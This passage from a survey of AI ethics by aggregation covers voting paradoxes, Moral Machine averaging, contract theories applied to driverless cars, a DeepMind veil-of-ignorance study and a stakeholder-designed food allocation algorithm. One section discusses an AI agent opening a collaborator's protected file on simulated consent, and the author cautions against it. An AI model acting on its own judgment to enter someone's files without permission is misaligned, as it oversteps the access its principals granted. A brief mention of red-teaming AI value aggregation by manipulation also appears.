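Suppose that passengers, pedestrians and cyclists each have one vote on three driving policies.

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | A | B | C |
| Pedestrians | B | C | A |
| Cyclists | C | A | B |

Passengers and cyclists prefer A to B, so A beats B by two to one. Passengers and pedestrians prefer B to C, and pedestrians and cyclists prefer C to A, so B beats C and C beats A by the same margin. Whichever policy a regulator adopts, two of the three groups prefer the same alternative. If the regulator holds a vote between two policies and then a vote between the winner and the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the agenda can choose the winner. The Borda count produces a tie, with three points for each policy.

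In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the trouble is general. With three or more options, no rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a consistent group ranking while also meeting three conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's order of two options depends only on how people rank those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
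- No single person's ranking always prevails.

Majority voting on each pair meets all three, but in the example it produces a cycle instead of a ranking. The Borda count always yields a ranking, with ties if necessary, but it violates independence. In an example from Noothigattu and colleagues, half the voters rank five options x, u, v, y, w and the other half rank them y, w, x, u, v. With one ballot of each kind, x beats y by six points to five. If u and v drop out, y beats x by three to two, although no voter has changed their mind about x and y.

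Their averaged model does not have this problem, because an outcome's score stays the same whatever the alternatives are. It avoids Arrow's result by counting how strongly each person seems to prefer one outcome to another, as well as how they rank them. To compare strength of preference between people, the model assumes that everyone's answers have the same amount of random variation. As a result, a person who answers very consistently gets larger weights than one who wavers, and has more influence on the average. Perhaps consistent people should have more influence, but no one asked the voters whether they agreed.

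### Sixty people against forty

Suppose that in a group of 100 people, 60 agree with each other about every dilemma, and so do the other 40. Under majority rule, the 60 win every case on which the two groups differ. A proportional rule would give the majority 60% of those cases and the minority 40%.

Averaging falls between the two if everyone is honest. Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, treat each group's weights as an arrow, so that the angle between two arrows shows how often the groups disagree. At 90 degrees they disagree in half of all cases, and at 180 degrees in all of them. The average is a third arrow between the two, closer to the majority's:

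minority's share of contested cases = (angle from majority to average) ÷ (angle from majority to minority)

For a minority of 40%, the formula gives these results:

| Angle between the groups | Cases on which they disagree | Contested cases the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 39% |
| 90° | 50% | 37% |
| 120° | 67% | 34% |
| 150° | 83% | 26% |

The minority therefore gets almost its proportional share when the groups mostly agree, but much less when they disagree strongly and the minority has the most to lose.

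The minority does worse if people answer strategically. The majority can exaggerate its view away from the minority's so that the average lands exactly on what the majority really wants. The minority can exaggerate too, but with 40% of the population it can turn the average at most about 42 degrees from the view the majority reports, and the majority can shift its report that far the other way. Feffer and colleagues prove that when neither group can gain by changing its answer, the majority wins every contested case. If the groups' views are nearly opposite, more than about 138 degrees apart in this example, no such stable pair of answers exists. Members of a group need not coordinate, because individuals who know the current average and the group sizes have the same incentives.

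Real populations are not two uniform blocs, and visitors to the Moral Machine had little reason to answer strategically, because no car would follow the result. They would have a reason once regulators used such a survey. Even without strategic answers, there is some evidence in the real data of a tilt towards the majority. *Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) tested voting rules on models learned from the Moral Machine, using 100 rounds of decisions on which the voters strongly disagreed. A single combined model of the voters performed much like ordinary approval voting, in which the option with the most supporters wins. The study interprets this as a bias towards plurality and majority opinion.

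Feffer and colleagues consider two replacements for the average. Taking the median of each weight removes an individual's reason to lie, but in the two-group example the median is simply the majority's view, so the minority has no influence even when everyone is honest. The other option is to use the preferences of one person drawn at random. Nobody gains by lying, and the minority prevails with a probability of 40%, but economists have called this method unattractive because it leaves so much to chance and ignores everyone except the person drawn.

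Whether a 40% minority should get its way in 40% of contested cases depends on the question. Proportionality is attractive for dividing small risks between cyclists and passengers, because each group has a legitimate claim to part of the benefit. It works poorly if 40% of people want cars to protect men before women, since a car that did so in 40% of contested cases would still discriminate. Somebody has to decide which kind of question it is before choosing the rule.

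### Choices that come before the vote

In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute argues that society has no single aggregate ethical view for a machine to adopt, so designers have to make three sets of decisions before they can consult anyone: standing (whose views count), measurement (how to identify those views) and aggregation (how to combine them).

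The voting-based system illustrates all three decisions. It gave standing to people who happened to visit a website, mostly young and male, and none to babies or dogs, although both appear among the victims. It measured the visitors' views by making them choose between two pictures, without the option of equal treatment that Bigman and Gray's participants usually chose. It combined their judgements by averaging. The public made none of these decisions, and could not have made all of them, because someone has to decide who may vote before a vote can be held.

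Baum's point holds even though some choices of standing are easier to defend than others. A random sample of road users, for example, is better than a self-selected one. But defending any choice requires an ethical reason, such as that people exposed to a risk should have a say in it, and a designer cannot get that reason by counting votes.

Anyone who understands these three decisions can also exploit them. In *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, Baum (2024) examined the problem from an attacker's side, a practice known as red teaming. An attacker could interfere with the count, or could change the society whose values the system aggregates, with fertility policy and genocide as Baum's extreme examples. Not all influence on public values is bad, so he thinks ethicists must first distinguish good manipulation from bad, and governance must then act on the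 distinction. He also suggests that AI ethics might consider alternatives to social choice.

The philosopher Hubert Etienne was harsher in *The Dark Side of the 'Moral Machine'* (2021). He warned that the voting-based system and others like it are dangerous for democracies, and argued that computational social choice has no place in ethical decision-making. If he is right, neither a better sample nor a fairer voting rule would help. His argument is strong against treating the winning option as the morally correct one, which LaCroix also objected to. It is less convincing against the modest use that Noothigattu and colleagues describe, where ethicists disagree and the car must still do something. Without a vote, somebody at the manufacturer chooses the setting. Parliaments also settle moral disagreements by vote, but they debate first and can repeal the result, and the voting-based system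 provides for neither.

### Why a vote cannot do all the weighing

Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025) press the objection further in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*. They distinguish combining people's opinions from two other tasks that also involve aggregation. One is weighing the different values at stake in a single option, and the other is dealing with uncertainty about the facts and about which moral view is right. They argue that designers who consult the public still perform these tasks, but in a place where they are harder to see.

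Their example is a program that must decide whether to remove a post containing the "Napalm Girl" photograph from the Vietnam War. The picture shows a naked child, which is a reason to remove it, but it is also in the public domain and a historical record, which are two reasons to keep it. A program that counts the reasons for each option will keep the post. Given the same facts, a program that lets any serious objection veto an option will accept neither.

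For uncertainty, Baum and Slavkovik offer a formula based on expected value:

u(a) = Σ Pr(c, v) × v(a, c)

Here a is an option, c a possible situation and v a moral view that assigns a value to the option in that situation. The program multiplies each value by the probability of that combination of situation and moral view, then adds up the results. The hard part is assigning probabilities to moral views, and the share of people who hold a view is not the same as the probability that it is right.

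Voters do some of the weighing themselves. When a visitor to the Moral Machine saves a child who is crossing illegally, she balances age against lawfulness. But the outcomes in the pictures were certain, and Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that their data contain nothing about probabilities or degrees of harm. A real car might face a 30% chance of injuring a cyclist and a 5% chance of killing its passenger. Nothing in the votes determines how to compare these risks, so an engineer must decide how, perhaps by multiplying the weights by the probabilities.

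Baum and Slavkovik add that some matters should not go to a collective vote. The economist Amartya Sen formalised the idea that individuals should have the final say on certain questions. For example, a person who objects to nudity may want her phone to block such images whatever other users think, and aggregating everyone's views would override her on something that is hers to decide. Baum and Slavkovik still see a role for public input, and they want designers to state their assumptions openly, let others challenge them and revise them when necessary.

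### What social choice theory can offer

The main defence comes from a group led by Vincent Conitzer, who had earlier proposed the medians for landfill and gasoline. Their 2024 paper, *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, concerns language models, which developers train on many people's ratings of the models' answers. The ratings conflict, so the developers are already aggregating opinions, whether or not they think of it as voting. Conitzer's group treats who gives the feedback, in what form, and how to combine it as open questions that social choice theory can help answer, and these questions are nearly the same as Baum's three decisions.

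The theory contributes a list of properties that a rule may or may not have. The group stresses independence of clones, which means that adding a near copy of an existing option should not change the result in favour of something else. Without this property, a developer could help an answer lose by offering raters several versions of it that split its support. Another property is strategy-proofness, which means that nobody gains by misreporting a preference. Feffer and colleagues showed how important this is. A third is anonymity, which means that it should not matter who cast which vote. Baum and Slavkovik find the first two relatively uncontroversial but question anonymity, because a person's cultural background or lived experience may sometimes justify giving her view special weight.

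Baum and Slavkovik present their paper as a disagreement with Conitzer's group, but both want developers to make their choices visible. A theorem can help with that, but developers still have to decide which properties of a rule matter. Kahng and colleagues preferred the Borda count to rules such as Copeland's, which ranks options by how many others they beat in pairwise contests, because Borda withstands prediction errors. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) instead judges rules by distortion, which is how far the total benefit from the winning option can fall short of the best available. Under a standard model of how people rank options, it proves the same upper bound on distortion for Borda and Copeland's rule. A designer therefore has a reason to choose Borda if they worry about prediction errors, but not if they worry only about this bound.

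Other work applies social choice theory to questions that do not resemble an election. *Representative Social Choice* (2024) treats the people and issues in a training set as a sample from a larger population and studies how well a rule that fits the sample represents everyone else. *Generative Social Choice* (2023) addresses the problem that many policy questions are too nuanced for a short list of options fixed in advance.

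## Hypothetical and actual agreement to rule by algorithm

A voting rule can combine people's judgements, but using one does not by itself give the losers a reason to accept the result. The usual reason given in the social contract tradition is that they agreed to the authority that imposes it. Philosophers have never settled what counts as agreeing, which matters for Rahwan's proposal because hardly anyone has signed or voted for anything concerning the algorithms that affect them.

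### Three kinds of consent

Chung and Schiff's *AI and the Social Contract* (2025) distinguishes explicit, tacit and hypothetical consent. Explicit consent is clear and deliberate agreement, as when a driver signs up for an insurance policy whose price depends on software that monitors her braking. Tacit consent is agreement that others infer from a person's actions. If a taxpayer keeps filing his returns on a government website, officials might conclude that he has accepted the program that selects returns for audit. Hypothetical consent is what reasonable people would agree to under specified fair conditions. A hospital could defend a program that ranks emergency patients by arguing that anyone would have chosen it without knowing how ill she would be.

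The driver and the taxpayer each did something that could count as actual agreement, but the hospital's patients did not. Chung and Schiff find that governments rarely let citizens give or withhold explicit consent to AI systems, so claims that the public has agreed usually have to rely on tacit or hypothetical consent.

### Hume on contracts that nobody signed

David Hume attacked the idea of actual agreement in his essay *Of the Original Contract* (1748). He observed that almost every government on record began in conquest or usurpation, without its subjects' consent. John Locke had argued that people consent tacitly when they live in a country and use its roads. Hume replied that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages has no real choice about staying. He compared the peasant to a man carried aboard a ship in his sleep, who does not consent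 to the captain's authority by staying aboard when he could leave only by jumping into the sea.

The taxpayer is in much the same position as the man on the ship. Chung and Schiff make this point about automated tax filing, digital identity checks and algorithmic welfare decisions, which people cannot avoid if they want to take part in society. The objection depends on how hard it is to leave, so it is weak against a music app that somebody could replace in five minutes. Continued use of such an app may be some evidence of consent, if the user knows what the algorithm does.

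Hume also asked why anyone should keep a promise to obey. He answered that society could not function if people broke their promises. But society could not function without obedience to government either, so the promise is an unnecessary step. By the same argument, a rule for driverless cars that prevents deaths would need no agreement behind it. That seems right about the need for some rule, but it does not help a regulator choose between rules that prevent the same number of deaths but distribute the remaining risk differently. An agreement could still make a difference to that choice.

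### Agreement under ideal conditions

John Rawls, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), replaced the historical contract with a hypothetical one. He described an "original position" in which people choose the principles of their society from behind a veil of ignorance. As *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* explains, they do not know their social status, race, gender, wealth, abilities or psychological dispositions, so they cannot favour rules that suit their own circumstances.

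Rawls argued that people choosing principles of justice without knowing their own place in society would choose equal basic liberties for everyone. They would allow social and economic inequalities only if the better positions were open to all under fair conditions and the inequalities benefited the least advantaged as much as possible. He compared their reasoning to maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* notes a dispute about how far the principles reach. Some philosophers apply them only to institutions that can legally coerce people. On that reading, they would govern a court's risk score but not, directly, a company's news filter.

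David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) has no veil. His bargainers know who they are and what they want, and each joins only if cooperation leaves her better off. Each starts by claiming the most she could get, then gives some of it up. Gauthier thought that rational people would settle on the outcome where the largest relative concession is as small as possible:

relative concession = (most she could gain − what she gains) ÷ most she could gain

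The two imaginary driving programs from Awad and colleagues' statistical trolley problem can serve as an example. Treat passengers and cyclists as two bargainers who can choose only between these programs, and count each group's gain as the lives saved compared with conventional cars:

| | Passengers saved | Cyclists saved | Passengers' concession | Cyclists' concession |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 65 | 15 | 18% | 0% |
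| Program B | 79 | 1 | 0% | 93% |

The largest concession is 18% under Program A and 93% under Program B, so they would settle on A. The calculation measures gains from the present situation, in which cars already kill 20 cyclists. Cyclists could object that even Program A is a loss compared with a world without cars, where none of them would die this way. Gauthier's own theory gives them some support, because it excludes from the bargain any advantages that people gained by making others worse off.

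T. M. Scanlon's *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) argues that an act is wrong if it would be ruled out by any set of principles for general conduct that nobody could reasonably reject. People know their own positions here too, but they are looking for principles that others with the same aim could accept, rather than the best deal for themselves. The test compares the objections that individuals could make to each principle. An elderly pedestrian could probably reject a rule that gave her less room than others on every journey if it brought each younger pedestrian only a tiny benefit, because many tiny benefits to different people do not add up to one large objection.

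### A contract that is no contract

Ronald Dworkin raised the best-known objection in a 1973 essay on Rawls. He wrote that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all", rather than a pale form of an actual one. Suppose a man would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday because he did not know its value, and on Tuesday he learns that it is worth far more. Nobody can make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday by pointing out that he would have accepted that price on Monday.

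Robert Nozick held a similar view in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). According to Chung and Schiff, he denied that people's agreement to an arrangement under imagined conditions gives anyone permission to impose it on them in reality.

The main reply concedes that hypothetical agreement does not bind people as a promise does, but holds that it shows whether someone can justify a rule to them. The owner of the painting was merely ignorant, and his ignorance on Monday has no connection with a fair price. Rawls's veil, by contrast, hides facts that he thought should not affect a choice of principles, such as one's own wealth or race. If a rule appeals only to people who know they will benefit from it, that is a reason to distrust it. Rawls said we should care about the original position because we in fact accept the conditions it describes, or could be persuaded to accept them. Dworkin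 himself thought the device could be useful as part of a deeper argument, which he took to rest on a right to equal concern and respect.

I find the reply convincing as far as it goes, though it makes the imaginary contract much less powerful than its name suggests.

 Anyone who rejects the imagined conditions can also reject the result, and somebody has to decide which facts the veil hides.

### A car behind the veil

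The philosopher Derek Leben turned Rawls's thought experiment into a procedure for cars in *A Rawlsian algorithm for autonomous vehicles* (2017). The car estimates each person's probability of survival under each action, then works out which action a self-interested person would agree to in a fair bargaining position. Following Rawls, Leben takes this to be the maximin choice. He does not want cars to copy people's moral reactions, and in *Ethics for Robots* he argues that engineers should judge such algorithms by how well they solve the problem of cooperation among self-interested organisms.

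Philosophical Disquisitions' *How to Build and Rawlsian Algorithm for Self-Driving Cars* (2017) works through a case in which four pedestrians stumble into the road in front of a car carrying one passenger. The car can brake but still hit the pedestrians, or swerve into a wall.

| | Passenger survives | Each pedestrian survives | Lowest probability | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | 99% | 5% | 5% | 1.19 |
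| Swerve | 1% | 99% | 1% | 3.97 |

The algorithm finds the lowest chance of survival that each action gives anyone, then picks the action for which that chance is highest. Here it compares 5% for braking with 1% for swerving, so the car brakes and hits the pedestrians. The number of people on each side does not affect the choice. If the pedestrians had a 1% chance when the car braked and the passenger a 5% chance when it swerved, the car would swerve. A difference of four percentage points therefore decides whether the car probably kills one person or four.

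If two actions tie for the best worst case, the algorithm sets the tied values aside and compares the next lowest. If the actions still tie after every comparison, it chooses at random. Leben added both steps to Rawls. How the car sets ties aside can change its choice. Suppose that the passenger and the four pedestrians would each have a 1% chance of survival in their bad case. If the car removes every 1% at once, only values of 99% remain and it chooses at random. If it removes them one person at a time, it next compares a 1% chance for going straight with a 99% chance for swerving, so it swerves and saves the four pedestrians.

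One objection Leben considers is that survival probabilities leave out how many years of life each person stands to lose. He replies that a designer could include them, using the quality-adjusted life years that health services already calculate. Philosophical Disquisitions points out that the car would then need everyone's score before a crash, which would require a lot of surveillance. Another objection is that the algorithm rewards vulnerability, since it spares the passenger on the grounds that hitting the wall would be so deadly. People might then take fewer precautions, but this effect is unlikely to be large, because such crashes are rare and precautions help in all the others.

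One complaint is that the car kills four people to spare one. Leben replies that people who really did not know their place in the crash might favour maximin, and that every moral rule gives strange results if followed consistently.

### Where maximin goes wrong

Keeling (2018), in *Against Leben’s Rawlsian Collision Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, argues that we have reason to reject Leben's answer. A more extreme case shows the kind of trouble his critique concerns. Eleven people are in danger, and the car has two options:

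| | One person | Each of the other ten | Lowest probability | Expected survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 1% | 99% | 1% | 9.91 |
| Option B | 2% | 2% | 2% | 0.22 |

Maximin selects Option B, which improves one person's chance of survival by one percentage point and almost certainly kills the other ten. Maximin would select the same option if there were ten million others.

One can find this wrong without being a utilitarian. Suppose someone behind the veil cares only about her own survival and is equally likely to be any of the eleven. Her chance of living is about 90% under Option A and 2% under Option B, so she would choose A. Leben's algorithm is supposed to calculate what a self-interested person would agree to, yet it chooses B. The economist John Harsanyi concluded more generally that people behind a veil would maximise the average outcome.

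Keeling's argument uses the Archimedean property, an assumption of standard decision theory. Roughly, if one outcome is much better than another, a small enough risk of something even worse should not be a reason to give up the better outcome. For example, people accept a small risk of a fatal crash when they drive to see a friend. Maximin violates this property because it judges options by their worst outcome, however unlikely a person is to end up in it. Keeling also doubts that the probability of survival is one of Rawls's primary goods, the things people want whatever else they want, even if survival itself is one.

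Rawls gave reasons for maximin that do not carry over to the crash. He thought it suited a chooser who cannot estimate the odds, who cares little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees, and who might otherwise face an outcome she could hardly accept. The car has estimates of the odds, and no one would be content with a guaranteed 2% chance of living. In a 1974 article, Rawls also wrote that he did not intend maximin for small-scale situations, such as how a doctor should treat patients.

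Scanlon's test gives a better answer here without adding up lives. The one person can object to Option A because he loses one percentage point under it, but each of the ten has a far stronger objection to Option B, under which she loses 97. In Leben's original case, the passenger stands to lose 98 points and each pedestrian 94, so their complaints are nearly equal. Scanlon allowed numbers to break a tie between equally serious claims, which would favour the pedestrians if 98 and 94 are close enough. The example therefore does not refute contract theory as a whole, but a designer cannot simply program "what people would agree to", because the answer varies with the theory of agreement.

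### Real people behind a veil

Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems with principles*, tested how people choose when they do not know their position. The researchers, most of them at the AI company DeepMind, recruited 2,508 people online for five studies. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees for rewards, in which some positions offered a rich harvest and others a poor one. The other three members were bots, though in most of the studies participants thought they were human.

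Participants chose the principle an AI assistant would follow in helping their group. The assistant could either help the most disadvantaged players or collect as many trees as possible, which meant helping those who already had the best positions. One group chose behind a veil, before learning their positions, while the control group already knew theirs.

In the first study, with 239 people, the odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged were 9.3 times as high behind the veil, although the estimate was very uncertain (2.7 to 37.6). In the second and third studies, with about 890 people each, the odds were 2.6 and 2.2 times as high. An increase of 2.6 times in the odds would raise a 50% share to about 72%. The third study used a real-time game in which people steered a character, so the effect did not depend on reading a description. In the fourth, people still chose to help the disadvantaged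 more often behind the veil when they knew that the others were bots, which is hard to explain if they chose out of concern for other people.

The effect was not statistically significant in the fifth study, where the researchers replaced the descriptions of the principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B". That study had only 235 participants, but the first study was about as small and found a strong effect. Words like "disadvantaged" in the descriptions may explain part of the effect.

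After the game, Weidinger and colleagues also gave each participant a new position and asked whether she would choose the same principle again. In the second study, some people who had chosen to help the disadvantaged now had a selfish reason to switch. Of these, 66% kept their choice if they had made it behind the veil, compared with 30% in the control group. People who had chosen the largest harvest were no more likely to keep that choice if they had made it behind the veil (29%, compared with 33% in the control group). Part of the difference among those who chose to help the disadvantaged may come from who made that choice in the first place. Many in the control group probably made it because they were disadvantaged themselves, and had no reason to continue once their position improved.

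Participants who mentioned fairness when explaining their choice were much more likely to have chosen to help the disadvantaged. In the first study, mentions of fairness accounted for about 51% of the variation in choices behind the veil, compared with 6.5% for attitudes to risk. Weidinger and colleagues conclude that the veil works mainly by making people think about fairness. These figures are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because participants explained their choices after making them, and people who have just chosen to help the worst-off are likely to call that choice fair.

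These results do not justify Leben's algorithm, because helping someone gather more trees is very different from sacrificing ten people for one percentage point, and participants could not choose a compromise. Weidinger and colleagues mention earlier experiments in which people supported hybrid principles that set a minimum for everyone and then maximised the total. In PsyPost's *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the veil of ignorance* (2023), the researchers cautioned that they had studied only one harvesting scenario and said it would be good to see whether the results vary across regions and cultures.

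The experiment does suggest that a public body could use the veil to seek actual agreement, by asking real people to choose a principle before they know how it will affect them. This is easy in a laboratory, where researchers assign the positions, but harder on a public panel about driverless cars, where members already know whether they cycle.

### Bargains that a machine works out

Asking everyone about every decision would take too long. *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (Levine, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI systems instead approximate the agreement people would reach, spending more effort when the stakes are higher. The paper calls this approach resource-rational, a term from cognitive science for making efficient use of limited time, information and computing power.

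Actual negotiation among the people affected, as in legislatures and citizens' assemblies, takes the most effort. It takes less effort for the system to simulate their negotiation, either in detail or by working out what would happen if everyone followed a certain rule. Applying a rule that an earlier negotiation, real or simulated, has already produced takes the least. A system can also save effort by settling many similar cases at once, for example by fixing how much weight to give each person's welfare.

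For the ideal agreement, they suggest a formula from the mathematician John Nash. It multiplies together everyone's gains compared with not cooperating:

mutual benefit of x = Δu₁(x) × Δu₂(x) × … × Δuₙ(x)

Here Δu₁(x) is what arrangement x adds to the first person's welfare. Multiplying the gains penalises arrangements that leave someone with almost nothing. For the passengers and cyclists, Program A scores 65 × 15 = 975 and Program B scores 79 × 1 = 79, although both save 80 lives. The system should then choose the method with the highest expected mutual benefit after subtracting a penalty for the computing, information and time it uses. It is hard to put this penalty on the same scale as a product of people's gains, and Levine and colleagues leave the detailed modelling of resource use and accuracy to future work.

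A first test compared four ways of prompting language models: asking them to answer directly, apply rules, simulate a bargain, or first choose between rules and bargaining based on how unusual the case was and how much was at stake. The main set had 240 cases in which an AI agent had to decide, for example, whether to open a research collaborator's protected file when it could not reach the collaborator. In the easy half, following the ordinary rule also led to the best outcome. In the hard half, breaking the rule would benefit everyone, including the person it protected.

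Models that applied rules did well on the easy cases and poorly on the hard ones. Simulated bargaining was almost perfect on both but produced the most text, which takes time and money. Models that chose their own method came in between, and the gain was clearest for o4-mini, the smallest model in the test. The accuracy figures should be read with some care, because Levine and colleagues wrote the answer key and based it on the result of an ideal bargain. A model told to simulate a bargain was therefore following the method behind the key.

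Dworkin's objection is especially pressing in the case of the file, because an agent that opens it acts on consent that the collaborator never gave. Levine and colleagues also describe a town that bans noise after 10 pm, where every neighbour has agreed to a New Year's Eve party. An AI system that knew this could justify an exception by their actual consent. In the file case, the collaborator might well be grateful, but an agent that guesses wrong has broken into someone's files. It would be safer to give simulated consent less weight when the person could answer within a reasonable time, or when the agent could not undo the damage.

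### Five theories and what each finds missing

Chung and Schiff compared what five social contract theorists require for legitimate authority and what kind of consent each accepts. They then applied the theories to governments' use of AI. Their analysis is based on texts and includes examples, but no new data on particular systems.

| Theorist | What AI governance lacks | What the theory overlooks |
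|---|---|---|
| Hobbes | Clear responsibility for decisions | Harms that come from opacity and profiling, not from disorder |
| Locke | Protection of rights, and decisions that people can reverse | People often cannot leave a system they depend on |
| Rousseau | Citizens' participation in writing the rules | Large societies offer few ways to take part directly |
| Rawls | Fairness to the disadvantaged | People cannot judge a system whose workings they cannot see |
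| Nozick | Freedom from coercion, with practical alternatives | Collective harms that violate no individual's rights |

Chung and Schiff find that none of the five theories anticipated private companies exercising authority across borders through opaque statistical systems. They propose combining the theories. Every AI system in government would have a named authority legally accountable for it, and citizens could reverse decisions that affect their rights. Assemblies would help write the rules, auditors would check for unfair effects, and people would keep a practical alternative. Where nobody can realistically opt out, Chung and Schiff suggest safeguards that approximate the conditions for consent. For instance, a tax authority could give citizens time to review and challenge a new algorithmic rule before it takes effect.

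Hobbes is a strange source for accountability because, although he wanted everyone to know who was in charge, he denied that subjects could punish their sovereign or accuse him of injustice. The larger difficulty is that the theories conflict. For example, a credit-scoring system might give poorer borrowers somewhat better terms at the expense of safer ones. Rawls's principle would favour this, while Nozick's would let the safer borrowers leave, and if enough of them left, the lender could no longer afford the better terms. Chung and Schiff do not say which principle should prevail.

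### What each kind of agreement could license

Rahwan uses both actual and hypothetical agreement without choosing between them. He writes that some parts of the social contract are explicit, such as marriage contracts and commercial transactions, while others are implicit in social norms. In both cases, he says, the contract embodies mutual consent to the use of force or social pressure against those who violate people's rights. In his closing section, he writes that modern political legitimacy comes from "the mutual agreement among free citizens". These passages sound like actual agreement, as does his plan to ask the public what it expects of machines. But when he discusses negotiation, he also appeals to hypothetical agreement, in the form of outcomes that rational actors would be willing to opt into, with Leben's algorithm as the example.

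Hypothetical and actual agreement can require opposite actions from the same car. Visitors to the Moral Machine website strongly preferred to save more lives. Leben's algorithm, which is based on hypothetical agreement, would hit four pedestrians to spare one passenger if the passenger were slightly less likely to survive a crash than the pedestrians were to survive being hit. Rahwan does not say which method should prevail.

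Suppose a regulator has to defend Program A to a passenger who would have been safer under Program B. If she took part in a fair decision to adopt Program A, or helped elect the parliament that adopted it, the regulator can tell her that she helped to make the rule or had a say in who made it. Actual agreement of this kind can give an institution authority to enforce a rule. People can also use it to choose between rules that are equally easy to justify, a choice that Hume's argument leaves open. But it does not bind people who had no part in the decision, such as foreign visitors, or people who went along with it because refusing would have been too great a burden. Nor does it make unfair terms fair.

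If the passenger took no part, the regulator can still tell her that Program A divides the benefits in a way she would have accepted had she not known whether she would be driving or cycling. She may dispute that argument. Arguments of this kind can be used to protect people who cannot consent, such as small children, and to oppose a rule that most people want. For example, a majority might vote for cars that protect men before women, but few people would choose such cars without knowing their own sex.

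Hypothetical agreement cannot authorise a manufacturer to impose a rule, and it cannot make anyone responsible for the results. Ito's hope that the public would accept responsibility for driverless cars' accidents therefore depends on actual and probably fairly explicit agreement, because people do not usually take on liability by answering a survey. Virtual democracy does not provide actual agreement either, because it only predicts how people would vote.

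Tallent (2025), in *Rousseau's "General Will" and AI*, favors actual agreement. He calls for renewing the social contract through public participation in choices about AI, supported by education and online platforms. Leben's approach requires no participation, only good estimates and the right theory of what people would accept. The eleven-person case makes it hard to be confident that a designer working alone would pick the right theory.

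## Stakeholders as designers of food and kidney allocation

Kahng and colleagues studied virtual democracy for 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit that saves food nearing its expiry date. When a shop or caterer calls in a donation, a dispatcher on staff picks an organisation to receive it, and a volunteer drives it there. For *WeBuildAI*, Lee, Kusbit and colleagues (2019) spent a year working with people on every side of this service, who designed an algorithm to advise the dispatchers.

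The charity wanted help because each dispatcher could face more than 100 donations on a busy day. Dispatchers also tended to pick organisations that were convenient or fresh in their memory, and 20% of the recipients ended up with 70% of the donations. Spreading the food more fairly may mean that volunteers drive further to reach poorer neighbourhoods, because donors and the recipients nearest to them are often in wealthier areas. The staff were unsure how to balance fairness against driving distance.

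### Who took part and what they could weigh

The researchers emailed the charity's contacts and recruited 23 participants: the three employees who oversee matching, eight recipient organisations, six donors and six volunteers, counting a couple who took part together as one volunteer. All but one of the participants were white. Only 15 completed all the individual sessions, because others' jobs or schedules changed.

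The people who eat the food had no part in the design. Lee and colleagues explain that these clients rarely know where a pantry's food comes from and that the charity had no contact details for them, so staff of the recipient organisations represented them. Clients can judge whether a poor neighbourhood should come before one without fresh food without understanding logistics, although these are fair reasons not to ask them about driving routes. The researchers planned to include clients later.

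Lee, Kim and Lizarondo, in *A Human-Centered Approach to Algorithmic Services*, had already studied fair ways to allocate the donations, and the factors came from that earlier work. There were eight:

- the travel time from donor to recipient
- the poverty rate, median income and access to fresh food in the clients' neighbourhood
- the number of clients
- the weeks since the organisation's last donation, and its total over three months
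- whether the food is common, like bread, or uncommon, like meat

The researchers kept the factors that people had mentioned most often, if reliable data on them existed. They left out an organisation's type and address because these might hint at its clients' race, age or gender and bias the answers.

### From paired comparisons to a vote

Each participant first compared 40 to 50 pairs of invented recipients, thinking aloud while choosing which of each pair should get a donation. A program learned a weight for each factor from these choices, using the same kind of weighted sum that Noothigattu and colleagues fitted to the choices of the Moral Machine's visitors. Participants then wrote a scoring rule by hand, for example by giving points for a high poverty rate. Later, 13 of them answered another 50 to 100 comparisons to retrain their learned models.

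Fifteen participants later compared their learned model with their handwritten rule without knowing which was which. Ten chose the learned model and five chose the rule. On 50 fresh comparisons, the learned models matched participants' answers 83% of the time on average and the handwritten rules 78%, though the learned models ranged from 56% to 94%. The director of a shelter and food pantry preferred his own rule even though it predicted only 76% of his answers, against 90% for the learned model. He thought a policy should come from principles, not case-by-case decisions.

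The method of asking also affected people's answers. One employee's handwritten rule favoured poorer areas, but the comparisons made her think about daily operations, so her learned model favoured short drives. She chose the learned model because travel time and the date of the last donation mattered most in practice. It is hard to say which model matched her real view.

When a donation comes in, every model ranks all the eligible recipients, and the program combines the rankings with a Borda count. The votes are weighted, since all but one of the participants thought that a group's influence should depend on its role. Their suggestions averaged 46 votes out of 100 for the staff, 24 for recipient organisations, 19 for volunteers and 11 for donors. Divided within each group, this gives an employee about 15 votes, a recipient organisation three and a donor fewer than two. The algorithm therefore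 does not satisfy anonymity, the property that Baum and Slavkovik questioned, but people who lose influence as a result agreed to this, including the donors, who thought they should have the least say.

Lee and colleagues consider it virtually impossible for anyone to gain by misreporting their views, because each model takes part in many unpredictable decisions. This seems too confident, because a large pantry stays large from one donation to the next and so would benefit on average from a rule that favours large organisations. The benefit would be small, however, with three votes in 100.

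The dispatcher sees the twelve highest-ranked organisations, with their scores and each stakeholder group's average ranking, and makes the final choice. Almost all participants welcomed this. One employee said a computer will never know which recipient loves peaches and makes peach pies.

### Past donations, allocated again

The researchers ran the algorithm on 1,760 donations from five months of 2018 and compared its choices with the dispatchers'. They measured inequality with the Gini index, which is 0 if every organisation gets the same number of donations and 100 if one gets them all.

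| | Dispatchers | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Gini index | 68 | 42 |
| Donations to the half of recipients that got least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate of clients' area | 18.3% | 21.6% |
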